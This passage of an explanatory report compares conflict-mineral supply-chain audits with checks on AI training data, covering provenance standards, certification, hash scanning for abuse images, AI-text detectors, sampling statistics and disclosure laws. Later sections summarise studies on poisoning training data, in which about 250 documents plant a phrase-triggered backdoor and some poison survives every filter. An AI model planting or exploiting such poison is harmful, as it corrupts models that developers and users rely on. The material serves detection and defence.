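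Unlike a plastic tag, a digital record can be tied to one particular item so that moving it to another is detectable. Under the C2PA standard, which camera makers and software companies developed for photographs, video and other media, a program signs a statement about a file's origin and binds it to the file with a hash. If somebody moves the statement to another picture, the hashes no longer match, so a seller can't collect spare statements and attach them to pirated images. A dishonest seller can still sign a false statement about an image it copied, and anybody can remove a statement from a file, so its absence proves little.

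### Certificates for models

Certification goes further because someone other than the seller checks the evidence. Fairly Trained, a non-profit that the composer and former Stability AI executive Ed Newton-Rex founded in 2024, certifies generative models whose developers had permission to train on the copyrighted work they used. Developers that rely on fair use don't qualify. Applicants describe their data sources and due diligence in writing, and Fairly Trained reviews their answers.

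This resembles a smelter audit more than a mine visit. A developer deceived by its broker could pass, because its file would contain a proper contract and a sensible policy. The customer would then see a certificate and might interpret it the way Samsung interpreted the RMI's list.

The mineral exporters' case suggests asking any company that shows a certificate which data the certifier examined and on what date, whether the certifier contacted anyone upstream of the company, and whether another certifier has refused or suspended the company or one with the same owners or address. The hedge funds ask vendors about lawsuits and official investigations in their questionnaire, but the answers would probably not reveal a private certifier's refusal. A developer should add a question about refusals and suspensions to its own form.

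### Proving what a model trained on

Cryptography can check one link much more strictly. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to prove that a model is the result of a declared procedure on a declared dataset. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller dataset.

The developer first commits to the data. Its software hashes every record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single short code remains. If anyone later adds, removes or alters a record, the final code changes. The commitment also covers a manifest of sources, processing steps, licences and quotas. The quotas can limit how much the developer takes from a given source.

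The developer then trains the model, and for each step its software produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others check that a calculation followed the rules without seeing its inputs. The method trains only a small set of added weights, an approach known as LoRA, and replaces some operations with approximations that are easier to prove. Further proofs combine these into a single certificate of about 4 to 6 megabytes, which anyone can check in under 200 milliseconds. The approximations raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 2% to 3%.

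Producing the proofs is the slow part, at 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step. One machine working in sequence would need two to four days to prove a run of 10,000 steps, which a company might accept for a medical or legal product. For pretraining on ten trillion tokens, the same machine would need about 2,600 years if each step covered a passage of 2,048 tokens, plus the extra time for updating all the weights.

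The certificate would rule out undeclared training data. If a developer declared 50,000 licensed documents and quietly added 5,000 pirated ones, the proof would fail. No mineral audit can similarly guarantee that only the listed bags of ore entered the furnace. However, the proof starts from a public base model and doesn't cover the data that model was trained on earlier. A developer could prove that a fine-tuning run used only licensed documents even if the base model had been trained on Books3.

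The other gap is at the first entry, where smugglers also got around the mineral tagging system. The commitment fixes whatever the manifest contains, so a false licence entry produces as valid a proof as a true one. Akgül and colleagues write that verifying training is "hollow without credible claims about the data". They treat provenance records as a necessary companion to the proofs, but those records still depend on whoever made the first entry.

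### Which company is the smelter?

Audits of training data would also need a chokepoint, and several kinds of firm could serve as one.

A dataset hub such as Hugging Face could require a source for every upload and compare new files with the hashes of known pirate collections, and a single change there would reach thousands of users. But it has no purchase contract with uploaders to use as leverage, and books or articles that a developer licenses directly never pass through it.

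Common Crawl feeds many other collections, so one thorough review of its methods would benefit everyone who uses those collections. But it is at the wrong end of the supply chain for such a review, close to the equivalent of the mine, and its records can't show whether a website had the right to publish a page. The big developers also run their own crawlers.

Data brokers buy, mix and resell data under contracts with both suppliers and buyers. Their equivalent in the coltan trade is the trading company between exporter and smelter. Global Witness found that traders and exporters often had the same owners or directors, and suspects that exporters used traders to obscure the supply chain. There are too many data brokers for them to serve as a chokepoint. A broker with a bad reputation can also start again under a new name more cheaply than a coltan exporter with a warehouse can.

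That leaves the developer as the counterpart of the smelter, because its training runs permanently merge data from many sources. Only a few companies train the largest models, they draw on every kind of supplier, and losing one of them as a customer matters to a vendor. On this comparison, the bank or hospital that builds a product on the finished model corresponds to the phone maker, which collects certificates from suppliers and reports the results. A developer may prefer to see itself in that role.

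An auditor at a developer would have one big advantage over an auditor at a smelter, because the developer can keep its raw material. The auditor could pick documents at random, trace each one through the broker to a named author or publisher, and ask whether they had agreed, which is the equivalent of visiting the mine. But like the smelter auditor, an auditor who sees only one developer's purchases couldn't tell what the same broker has sold to other developers.

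A small number of unlicensed datasets cause most of the problems with open data. From the start, several developers could jointly pay for one investigation of each of these datasets and publish the results, including those for datasets that fail.

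## Testing the data itself instead of the paperwork

The people who tag bags of coltan can lie or take bribes. The ore also holds evidence about its origin, because its chemistry and tantalum content depend on the rock it came from. A mine can't sell more than its miners dig. An inspector can test the ore, measure how much the miners dig, and check whether the results fit the documents.

### Three tests for ore

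Germany's federal geological agency, BGR, has been developing a chemical test called the analytical fingerprint since 2006. BGR's *Introduction to the Analytical Fingerprint* explains that the laboratory compares a sample from a shipment with stored reference samples from the mine named in the documents to check whether the documented origin is plausible. For coltan, BGR reports that the method can distinguish dig sites a few hundred metres apart. The ore must be sampled before smelting, which destroys the chemical pattern.

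The laboratory also has to decide how different two samples may be before it rejects the claimed origin. Gäbler, Schink and Gawronski (2020), in *Data Evaluation for Cassiterite and Coltan Fingerprinting*, tried two cutoffs on seven samples of tin ore from one deposit, testing each sample against the others. The looser cutoff wrongly rejected none of them. The tighter one wrongly rejected no comparisons for five of the samples, half for another and one in six for the last. A loose cutoff protects honest miners but also makes it easier for ore from a similar deposit to pass.

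Rwanda has repeatedly refused to apply the fingerprint and has questioned its reliability, according to an unnamed expert whom Global Witness interviewed. As a result, nobody has yet used the method for its intended purpose, although it cost millions of dollars to develop.

The second test uses the coltan's tantalum content, or grade, which exporters usually have measured anyway. Global Witness saw a laboratory report for one sample with a grade above 41%, while Rwandan coltan typically has a much lower grade. The laboratory company, Alex Stewart International, has worked in Rwanda for 20 years, and Global Witness argues that the company should have treated the result as a red flag. The company said it was unable to comment. Grade is a crude test, though, because smugglers often mix Congolese ore with Rwandan ore, and the mixture can have an unremarkable grade.

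The third test compares exports with what the mines could have produced. Rwanda's official coltan exports rose from 1,046 tonnes in 2021 to 2,743 tonnes in 2025. The Rwanda Development Board, a government agency, puts the country's yearly output of tin, tantalum and tungsten minerals at 8,000 to 9,000 tonnes, which would make such exports look possible. UN experts found that data from the national statistics office, independent geological studies and the records of the tagging scheme ITSCI all contradict that figure. Other countries reported importing more than 2,900 tonnes of Rwandan coltan in 2024, about 500 tonnes more than Rwanda reported exporting. Trade statistics contain many errors, so the gap is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove smuggling.

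Global Witness pointed out that tantalum ore rose from 21% of the minerals ITSCI tagged in 2020 to 31% in 2024. ITSCI replied that such aggregate figures offer limited insight and that plausibility checks work better on a single mine or transaction. A national total can indeed rise because one large mine opens, and it can't show which bags came from Congo. But checks on single mines can miss small excesses. Suppose 200 mines each dig 5 tonnes a month and sell 5.5. An inspector probably wouldn't question half a tonne, yet the country would be exporting 100 tonnes a month that its mines didn't produce. Both checks are useful, but outsiders can only do the aggregate one because ITSCI keeps its figures for each mine confidential.

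These tests are harder to cheat than a tag. One dishonest official can put a genuine tag on smuggled ore, but to pass a fingerprint test, a smuggler has to swap the sample, corrupt the laboratory or find ore with matching chemistry. Still, a match shows only that the ore is consistent with its documents.

Unlike a mineral, a text file has no chemistry to test, and a pirated copy of a novel can be identical to a purchased one. But some defects leave traces in the data that a developer can look for if it keeps its files.

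### Comparing text with known collections

The simplest test is to search the training data for text the developer already knows to be protected or pirated. Software cuts each document into overlapping runs of, say, 20 words, turns each run into a short code, and looks up the codes in an index built from a reference collection, such as the books in a pirate library. A copied book will share tens of thousands of runs with the index, while a review that quotes two sentences will share a handful.

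The error rate depends on how much overlap counts as a match. If the threshold is too low, the test flags quotations, Bible verses and standard legal clauses, and if it is too high, the test misses excerpts. Exact matching also misses translations and reworded text, because altering one word in every 20 leaves no run of 20 matching words. In the Ross case, an expert and a judge therefore had to read the texts side by side to identify the copied Westlaw headnotes.

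A developer that collected pirated books to build an index would be copying them itself. It would be safer for a publishers' association to build the index and let developers look up codes in it.

A match also doesn't show which copy the vendor used. If a delivery contains a novel that is also in LibGen, the vendor may have bought it legitimately. Mistakes in the file are better evidence, because two people who scan the same book seldom get the same misread words and missing pages. If the vendor's file has the same errors as the pirated one, both probably come from the same scan, and the developer can ask the vendor for the receipt.

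Near-duplicate search finds altered copies. It compares fingerprints like those proposed for registering opt-outs and reports pairs whose similarity passes a threshold. Again, the threshold determines how many altered copies it misses and how many pairs it wrongly flags.

The method can also reveal copying within a single delivery. If a vendor says that 2,000 people wrote answers independently, the answers should differ. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had paid online workers to write free-text answers. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers that a language model wrote, and 14 of the 44 cited high similarity between different workers' answers as a sign. Honest answers to a narrow question will also resemble one another, so a developer should compare the similarity with that of a batch it trusts.

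### Illegal images and the audit of LAION-5B

Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes of confirmed abuse images. A company can compare its own files with a list without anybody looking at the pictures. A cryptographic hash matches only an exact copy, so it almost never raises a false alarm but misses an image that somebody has resized. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, stays similar after small changes, so it catches more copies but raises more false alarms.

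LAION-5B, a list of 5.8 billion captioned image links published by the non-profit LAION, helped train the image generator Stable Diffusion. LAION had filtered the list for illegal material before publishing it. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, audited it for the Stanford Internet Observatory using both kinds of hash, a search for images similar to known abuse images, and automatic classifiers. According to 404 Media, Thiel found 3,226 suspected abuse images, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023.

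In August 2024 LAION published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. LAION (2024) describes matching the dataset against 16.2 million hashes from Britain's Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, as well as Thiel's hashes. LAION removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008. It concluded that filters alone are not reliable enough and advised anyone who collects data from the web to get hash lists.

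The number of matches depends heavily on the list used. The Canadian list matched 1,129 entries, but the British one matched only 18. Thiel's much shorter list matched 1,714, which is unsurprising because it came from an audit of the same dataset. A developer that used only the British list would have removed under 1% of the 2,236 links that LAION took out. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. That is fair for images on the lists, but hash matching can't find images that nobody has reported.

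LAION was able to do this quickly because it had calculated a hash for every image in early 2023 to prevent anybody from replacing the pictures behind its links, for example by buying a lapsed domain. Anyone who downloads the images now can check them against the same hashes. People with an old copy of LAION-5B can compare it with the new list and delete whatever the new list leaves out. The removed entries include tens of millions of harmless links, so the comparison doesn't reveal which ones were illegal.

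Abusive images can make up a much larger share of a smaller dataset. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection found nearly 680 known or suspected abusive images in NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 pictures that researchers use to build detectors of explicit content. That is about one image in a thousand, compared with about one in 2.6 million for the links LAION removed.

Amazon's scan of its training data produced mostly false alarms because the company had chosen what a spokesperson called an "over-inclusive threshold" in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Such a threshold works well for filtering data but produces poor reports to the authorities. *The Work Never Stops* (2026), by NCMEC, the American clearinghouse that receives these reports, counted 1.1 million from Amazon's AI services in 2025 and found no actionable information in them.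 NCMEC also received more than 12,000 reports about training data from others. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon replied that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that its reports would lack the necessary detail. A hash can identify an image, but investigators also need the address where the collector found it, which only a collection log can supply.

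### Machine-written text sold as human

A buyer who pays people to write answers wants their own words, because a language model's answers may contain errors that the model being trained will learn, and the terms of the service that produced them may forbid training on them. Scraped text can also contain AI writing. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of the pages that Common Crawl collected in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was 27.5% on the sites with the fewest important links to them and 11.6% on the most central sites. A vendor that claims to sell recent web text with no AI writing in it should have to explain how it removed the AI text, because about 70 of 299 randomly chosen pages would contain some.

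Detection software looks for patterns that language models tend to produce. Some detectors are classifiers trained on both human and AI writing, and others measure how predictable the text is to a language model. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on abstracts of academic papers. The table gives the results for papers from 2013 to 2015, before modern chatbots existed.

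| Version of the abstract | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Original, reworded by AI | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| New abstract that AI wrote from the article | 97.4% | 84.3% |
| All AI versions, after software designed to hide AI use | 1.5% | 4.0% |

These detectors seldom flagged text written entirely by people, but a seller can easily evade them. They also flagged many human-written abstracts that AI had only reworded. A contract for human-written text therefore has to state whether workers may use AI to correct their own drafts. Otherwise, the developer and vendor could disagree about whether a flagged answer is a defect.

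Error rates also vary with the kind of text. Visokay and colleagues found that one open detector, Binoculars, caught only about 15% of AI text in languages other than English, so they did not use it for those languages. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 26.6% of theology abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and 2.1% of chemistry abstracts, but they couldn't tell how many of the theology flags were mistakes. Detectors can also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 articles and found that the two disagreed on 118. Pangram labeled 108 of those as AI, while GPTZero labeled them as human.

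A developer should judge the batch as a whole and be cautious about individual answers. Suppose it buys 10,000 answers and its detector wrongly flags one human text in 10,000. A batch written entirely by people would produce about one flag. If the detector flags 300, the vendor can't plausibly blame chance, and the true number of machine-written answers is probably higher because the detector misses some. But a worker shouldn't lose pay over a single flag, which could be a false one.

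Evidence about how people worked can help too. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had seen machine-written answers, 28 noticed that workers finished unusually fast. Nine learned from the workers themselves that they had used AI, and only five used detection software. A developer can ask its vendor for the time spent on each answer and for earlier drafts. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

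### Planted markers and headcounts

A rights holder can make its own text easier to trace by planting a marker that nobody else would write, such as an invented sentence or a random string. Mapmakers have long drawn nonexistent streets for the same reason. False alarms are practically impossible with a string of 20 random letters, which has about 2 × 10²⁸ possible forms. Misses are common, because the collector may not have taken the marked page or a quality filter may have deleted the string as nonsense. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that when developers use a model to rewrite web text before training, odd strings tend to disappear but many claims in ordinary prose survive. An invented fact is therefore a more durable marker than a random string.

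Reddit used a marker in its dispute with SerpApi and Perplexity. It says it published a test post that only Google's search engine could reach, and that Perplexity's answers contained its text within hours. If the allegation is true, Perplexity got the post through Google.

A publisher can extend the method by giving each licensee a slightly different text. Suppose it puts one invented sentence in the archive it sends to a media-monitoring firm and another in the archive it sends to a university. If the first sentence turns up in a vendor's delivery, the text came through the monitoring firm, whatever source the vendor's contracts list. The developer would need the publisher to check the delivery for the markers, because vendors could remove them if the list were published.

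The nearest equivalent to checking a mine's output is to compare the volume of data with the number of people who agreed to supply it. Suppose a vendor offers 600 million words of new written conversation, collected over six months from 2,000 people with signed consent forms. That is 300,000 words each, or about 2,400 per working day, which a full-time writer might manage. But if the payment records show that people worked five hours a week, each of them would have had to write about 38 words a minute without pausing. Either the vendor used more people than it has consent forms for, or much of the text came from somewhere else.

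This check depends on a realistic ceiling, which the seller has a reason to inflate, as happened with Rwanda's production claims. Payment records are better evidence than the vendor's count of contributors because they are harder to fake. The developer should also look at totals for each person, since a reasonable average can hide one account that produces 20,000 words a day. The check is nearly useless for data that already existed, because a vendor can sell the same file any number of times.

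### What a random sample can show

Nobody can read ten million documents, so reviewers read a sample. If a share p of the documents is defective, the chance that n randomly chosen documents are all sound is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

With the figures from the Mobilewalla example, a defect rate (p) of 1% and a random sample (n) of 299 documents, the chance of finding no defect is just under 5%. A developer that finds none can therefore be 95% confident that the defect rate is below 1%. For any large sample with no defects, dividing three by the sample size gives nearly the same upper limit at 95% confidence, so 1,000 sound documents put it at about 0.3%. The size of the collection barely matters as long as the sample is a small part of it.

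But 1% of ten million is 100,000, so the dataset could still contain tens of thousands of pirated articles even if a sample of 299 is clean. A sample that small is also likely to miss rare defects. If 250 of the ten million documents are poisoned, even a sample of 1,000 has only about a 2.5% chance of including one. For a 95% chance, the developer would have to sample about 119,000.

That sample is 1.2% of the collection, and the percentage stays the same as the collection grows. To have the same chance of drawing one of 250 poisoned documents from three billion, the developer would need to sample about 36 million documents. Reviewers also have to recognise a poisoned document when they read it. If they notice only half, the sample needed from ten million documents rises to about 237,000. Even a successful search may find only one poisoned document and leave the other 249 in the collection.

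Developers can improve their chances of finding pirated documents by sampling each supplier separately. Suppose a broker's package combines material from 100 suppliers, and one supplier's documents, which make up 0.1% of the package, are all pirated. A random sample of 299 documents from the whole package has about a 26% chance of including at least one of them. Taking ten documents from each supplier gives a sample of 1,000 that is certain to include ten pirated ones. This works only if the broker discloses which supplier provided each document, which is another reason to insist on that information.

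### Poisoned documents

The number 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a 2025 study by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions. They trained 72 models from scratch with different amounts of poisoned text, which taught a model to produce gibberish when given a particular phrase. The attack worked with 250 documents but not with 100. For the largest model, those 250 made up 0.00016% of the training text, so a larger training set makes the poison harder to find but doesn't protect the model.

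The study trained models to produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour. Teaching a model a harmful behaviour that depends on circumstances may take more documents. Further training on clean data weakened the effect in some tests, and the researchers didn't test whether the effect survives the later stages of training that turn a raw model into an assistant.

In July 2026 Graf and colleagues studied how much planted text gets that far. They simulated outsiders adding text to web pages, without touching real sites, and ran the pages through the filters that open-model developers use. The filters removed most of the planted text, but the small share that survived would still make up more of a typical training set than all of Wikipedia does. Removing duplicate documents made no difference, perhaps because each planted passage sat on a page whose other text was unique. Training small models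 on such text shifted their preferences in the intended direction. Later training on clean instructions weakened the shift, more so in the larger models. That is mildly reassuring, but the largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters.

Filters have improved, at least for some kinds of data. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for images paired with text that found 98.44% of poisoned items on average and wrongly flagged 5.38% of clean ones. The best competing filter found 46.90% and wrongly flagged 23.04%. With TraceGuard's error rates, a scan of ten million items that include 250 poisoned ones would flag about 246 of them, along with about 538,000 clean ones. A developer could discard everything flagged and lose little, but it couldn't use the flags to accuse a supplier, because only about one in 2,200 flagged items would be poisoned.

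However, a filter that catches attacks its makers know about may miss new ones. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study of smaller fine-tuning datasets, found that some poisoned data survived every content filter tested. It recommends combining provenance checks with audits of the trained model.

### Which defects need which check

Sampling works when a defect affects a large share of a supplier's data. If the defect is rare but known, the developer has to scan every item. If nobody knows what the defect looks like, the developer has to rely mainly on the source.

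| Defect | Usual pattern | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Pirated collection sold as licensed | Most of one supplier's files | Ten or more random files from each supplier |
| AI text sold as human | Often a large share of a batch | Detector and working times on a random sample |
| Abuse images on a hash list | One in a thousand to one in millions | Hash scan of every image |
| Known protected works scattered through web text | Rare | Overlap search of every document |
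| Poisoned documents | Perhaps a few hundred in billions | Filter every document, limit who can add data, audit the model |
| Missing consent | Any share | No content test; check records and contact the source |

Matching hashes takes so little computing power that a company can check every one of billions of files and repeat the check when the list of hashes grows. Running a language model over every document takes far more, so a developer may reserve that for the data with the most influence on the finished model.

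Fine-tuning sets deserve that extra care. They are much smaller than the web data used earlier in training, and the 2025 poisoning study found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share in fine-tuning too. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each of 50,000 examples would need about 1,700 hours, roughly a year of work. A large developer could afford that, and it would catch many bad examples. The kind of poison Draganov and colleagues describe would probably get past the reviewer, so the developer also needs to know who wrote the examples, which model they used, if any, and who could change the files before delivery.

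## Disclosure laws: what companies must publish and what that has achieved

A novelist who suspects that a model was trained on her books can't run any of the tests described above, because only the developer has the training data. A hospital choosing between two models has the same problem. The European Union and California now require developers to publish a description of their training data. The United States began requiring similar disclosures about conflict minerals more than a decade ago, and companies have since filed thirteen rounds of reports.

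### What the minerals law asks of a company

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, required the SEC to write a disclosure rule for tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold from the DRC and its neighbours. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012, and companies first filed in 2014. *Conflict Minerals* (2024), a report by GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the steps companies follow under the rule.

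A company that reports to the SEC first decides whether any of its products needs one of the four metals. If so, it makes a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry". The SEC did not prescribe a method, but the company must inquire in good faith and may rely on reasonably reliable statements from its suppliers. If it has reason to believe the metal may come from the region and may not be scrap, it must investigate the source, the chain of custody, and whether armed groups benefited. It files a report on that due diligence and posts the report on its website.

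The rule does not ban buying conflict minerals. A company could report that its tantalum had financed a militia and still comply with section 1502. The pressure has to come from customers and investors who read the report and object.

### A court ruling and a partial retreat

The original rule also made companies name any products "not found to be 'DRC conflict free'". In April 2014 a federal appeals court upheld most of the rule but held that forcing a company to say this about its own products violated its First Amendment right to free speech. SEC staff then announced that companies need not use the labels, and that a company needed an independent audit of its due diligence only if it chose to call a product conflict free. None of the 100 filings GAO sampled for 2023 used the label. Seven of the 1,017 companies that filed that year submitted an audit.

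In 2017 SEC staff went further and said they would not recommend enforcement against a company that made the country-of-origin inquiry but skipped the due diligence and the report on it. Due diligence is the step that might reveal who profited from the ore. The commissioners are not bound by the staff's position and could still bring a case, but the relief remains in effect, according to *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026), a reminder from the law firm Skadden to its clients.

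GAO estimates that 94% of the 2023 filers did due diligence anyway, and one industry source attributed this to market pressure and the fear of losing business. Others told GAO that some companies had taken the 2017 statement to mean they could safely ignore the rule. The number of filers fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022 before rising by twelve, though mergers and companies leaving the stock market explain some of the fall.

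### What the filings reveal

An estimated 62% of the companies that did due diligence for their 2023 filings could not determine where their minerals came from. Another 33% concluded that the minerals may have come from the region, 5% gave no clear answer, and none ruled the region out. The share that could not determine the origin was 53% for 2022, but each estimate comes from a sample and has a margin of error of up to ten percentage points, so the increase may be due to chance.

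Only 15% could say whether their minerals had benefited armed groups, and all of those companies said the minerals had not. Some companies have probably found otherwise, but a company that traces its tin to a militia has good reason to change supplier before the filing is due, and one that cannot trace its tin has no finding to report.

Much of the ignorance comes from the surveys that companies send to their suppliers. GAO found that 43% of filers complained of incomplete or inaccurate replies. Some suppliers answer for their whole catalogue, so a phone maker that buys one type of connector receives a list of the smelters behind every connector the supplier sells. The smelter audit programmes have better information but treat it as commercially sensitive. One approach combines the source countries of all participating smelters into a single list, so a company cannot tell which countries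 its own minerals came from.

The filings did improve in one respect. The share of companies that reached a preliminary finding from the first inquiry rose from 49% in 2015 to 63% in 2023, a statistically significant increase. Nearly all of the increase came from companies reporting that their minerals may have come from the Congo region. These companies may be buying more there or may know more about their sources, but either way their filings are more useful to a reader than ones that list the origin as unknown.

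### The boycott that came before the first report

Congo supplied about 15% of the world's coltan and far smaller shares of its tin, tungsten and gold, so manufacturers could easily buy elsewhere. Many did so long before any filing was due. In September 2010, two months after Congress passed the law, President Joseph Kabila banned artisanal mining, which is done with hand tools, in three eastern provinces. He lifted the ban in March 2011. On 1 April a coalition of electronics companies that included Apple, HP and Dell stopped buying from smelters that could not prove that their ore had not funded conflict. The Malaysia Smelting Corporation, which had taken up to 80% of eastern Congo's tin, stopped buying there.

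*More legislation, more violence?* (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018) explains why companies stopped buying. Those that continued had to try to document their whole supply chain, which was expensive and might not succeed, and they risked public shaming if they got it wrong. Companies lost very little by leaving. Some Chinese buyers, whom the law did not reach, stayed and paid much less for the ore.

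Before the law, between 710,000 and 860,000 people worked as artisanal miners in the eastern provinces. Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016), in *Unintended consequences of economic sanctions for human rights*, studied how the collapse in trade affected their children. They used a 2013 household survey in which mothers reported births and deaths since 2007, and matched each village to a map of mines.

The economists tried to separate the boycott's effect from everything else happening in Congo by using two comparison groups. They measured how infant mortality changed after July 2010 in villages within 20 kilometres of a tin, tantalum or tungsten mine inside the zone that the US State Department had mapped as a conflict area. They compared this with the change in villages inside the zone but further from such mines, which lived through much of the same politics and fighting. They also used villages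 near the same kinds of mine outside the zone, which faced the same world prices but no boycott.

Their conservative estimate is that the legislation raised deaths in the first year of life from 60 to 146 per 1,000 births in the affected villages. Mothers there used fewer health goods, such as malaria bed nets. They found no effect in villages near gold mines, where the boycott had little force because gold was easy to smuggle. This is a good reason to doubt that the war alone explains the result, since it would presumably have reached the gold villages too.

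An increase of 86 deaths per 1,000 is very large. The estimate relies on mothers' memories and covers a period that ended in 2013, with the boycott still in place, so it is weak evidence about conditions once tagged ore could be sold again. The economists also calculated that, to offset the extra deaths, the law would have had to prevent 116 violent events around a village in a child's first year. Only 29 of the 7,697 infants in the sample lived anywhere that violent.

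### Did the violence fall?

Congress wanted the law to bring peace by cutting off armed groups' money. Stoop and colleagues tested whether it did, following 70 territories of eastern Congo from 2004 to 2015 and using the locations of 2,282 mines. They extended an earlier study by Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim, whose data covered 659 mines and ended in 2012. In affected territories with an average number of gold mines, battles became 44% more frequent than before the law, looting 51%, and violence against civilians 28%.

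Their explanation is that a militia that taxes a tin mine every week has a reason to keep the miners alive and working. When nobody buys the tin, the militia can rob the villagers instead or fight another group for a gold mine, and unemployed miners may join it for the pay. Jeffrey Bloem, in a 2023 study that GAO cites, found 42% to 51% fewer workers at the tin, tantalum and tungsten mines that researchers visited, and roughly a doubling of the probability of conflict through 2016.

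GAO ran its own analysis, covering the period to the end of 2022, and found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo. It also found that violence had spread, mainly to territories with small-scale gold mines, where the monthly chance of any violent event rose by between 43% and 95% over its earlier average. The SEC disputed some of the methods, and GAO made adjustments but kept its conclusions.

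These studies cannot easily separate the law's effects from those of a rebellion that started for other reasons, because the law most affected the territories where armed groups were strongest. M23 captured the capital of North Kivu in 2012, in the middle of the period these studies cover. The statistical models account for fixed differences between territories and for changes that affect all of them equally, but the effect of a war concentrated in a few territories is harder to remove. Several teams found that violence moved towards gold, the one metal the system could not trace, and their agreement is more persuasive than any single percentage.

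Almost all of this research also measures effects from July 2010, before any company had disclosed anything, and treats the law, Kabila's ban and the manufacturers' boycott as one event. A 2024 study by Bok Baik and colleagues started in 2014, when the filings began. According to GAO's summary, conflict then became less likely in territories with an average number of tin, tantalum and tungsten sites, and more likely in those with an average number of gold sites. If that is right, the panic before the rule did much of the damage, and the later reporting, together with the tagging schemes, helped reduce conflict around tin, tantalum and tungsten sites but worsened it for people living near gold mines.

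Other evidence is similarly mixed. A 2020 evaluation found that households in areas with tagging schemes reported less interference by undisciplined soldiers but did not feel more secure. By 2023 armed groups, army units or criminal networks were interfering at 35% of the tin, tantalum and tungsten sites that researchers visited, compared with 55% of the gold sites.

### The campaign to end the rule

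In September 2025 the SEC withdrew its long-planned update of the rule from its agenda, according to *SEC posts updated rulemaking agenda* (Society for Corporate Governance, 2025), so the old text stays as the court left it. In January 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a repeal bill, which the Financial Services Committee approved by 30 votes to 24, according to the bill-tracking page *To amend the Securities Exchange Act of 1934* (wtfvote.us, 2026). The committee reported its version, *H. R. 7085* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in March. The bill went onto the calendar for a vote of the full House, which had not happened by mid-June.

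In a letter of 2 June, the chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, French Hill, and its vice chairman, Huizenga, then asked President Donald Trump to decide whether the recent peace accords between the DRC and Rwanda justified ending the disclosure duty altogether (House Financial Services Committee, 2026). At a minimum, they wanted him to revise or waive it. They put the cost to companies at an estimated $709 million and six million staff hours, and argued that the rule had driven American firms out and left the market to China. They also quoted a Rwandan minister who told Congress in 2015 that the result was an "Africa-free" minerals market. The National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), a lobby group, has made a similar request to the State Department.

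The two options in the letter have different legal tests. The President can end the duty once armed groups no longer directly take part in and benefit from the trade, which would be hard to claim while M23 taxes coltan from Rubaya. To revise or waive the duty, he needs only to find that national security requires it. Trump does not appear to have answered the letter publicly, and companies must still file.

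The committee uses the research selectively. It cites the finding that violence did not fall, and Parker and Vadheim's work on looting, but leaves out the improvement that Baik and colleagues found after 2014. Its complaint about cost also deserves some caution. In 2011, NAM forecast an initial cost of $9.4 billion to $16 billion, at least thirteen times the estimate the committee now quotes.

### The European summary of training data

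The EU's AI Act goes further than section 1502 by requiring developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they trained on, which the European Commission can enforce with fines. But unlike section 1502, it does not require them to investigate anything.

The Commission published the template in July 2025. The developer identifies itself and the model, and gives the amount of training data for each kind of content in broad bands. The top band for text is anything over ten trillion tokens, so Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 gives no more exact figure than that. The developer then describes its sources under separate headings for public datasets, licensed and other private datasets, scraped websites, users' data and synthetic data. The last part covers how the developer respected opt-outs and removed illegal content.

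The required level of detail depends on the type of data. Developers must name large public datasets. For scraped data, they must list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content taken, though small companies can give a shorter list. For licensed data, they need only state that they have agreements with rights holders, without naming them. They can describe other private datasets in general terms unless the datasets are publicly known.

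If a crawler collects text from five million websites, the list will contain 500,000 of them. A village newspaper may be left off even if the developer took every article it ever published. If the newspaper is listed, its editor learns that the developer scraped the site, but not which articles it took or whether it took them before or after an opt-out.

The headings also give developers an incentive to buy scraped data from brokers. A developer that scrapes a site, or commissions the scraping, may have to name the site, while one that buys a finished package from a broker who scraped the same site can describe the package in a sentence. If disclosure moves business towards the least visible source, as it seems to have moved fighting towards gold, the place to look for that shift is in private datasets from brokers.

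The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duty since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers that sign the voluntary code of practice on copyright must still publish the summary.

### California's AB 2013

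California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems that the public in California can use, including any released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. The developer must post a high-level summary of the datasets on its website, with twelve items. They include:
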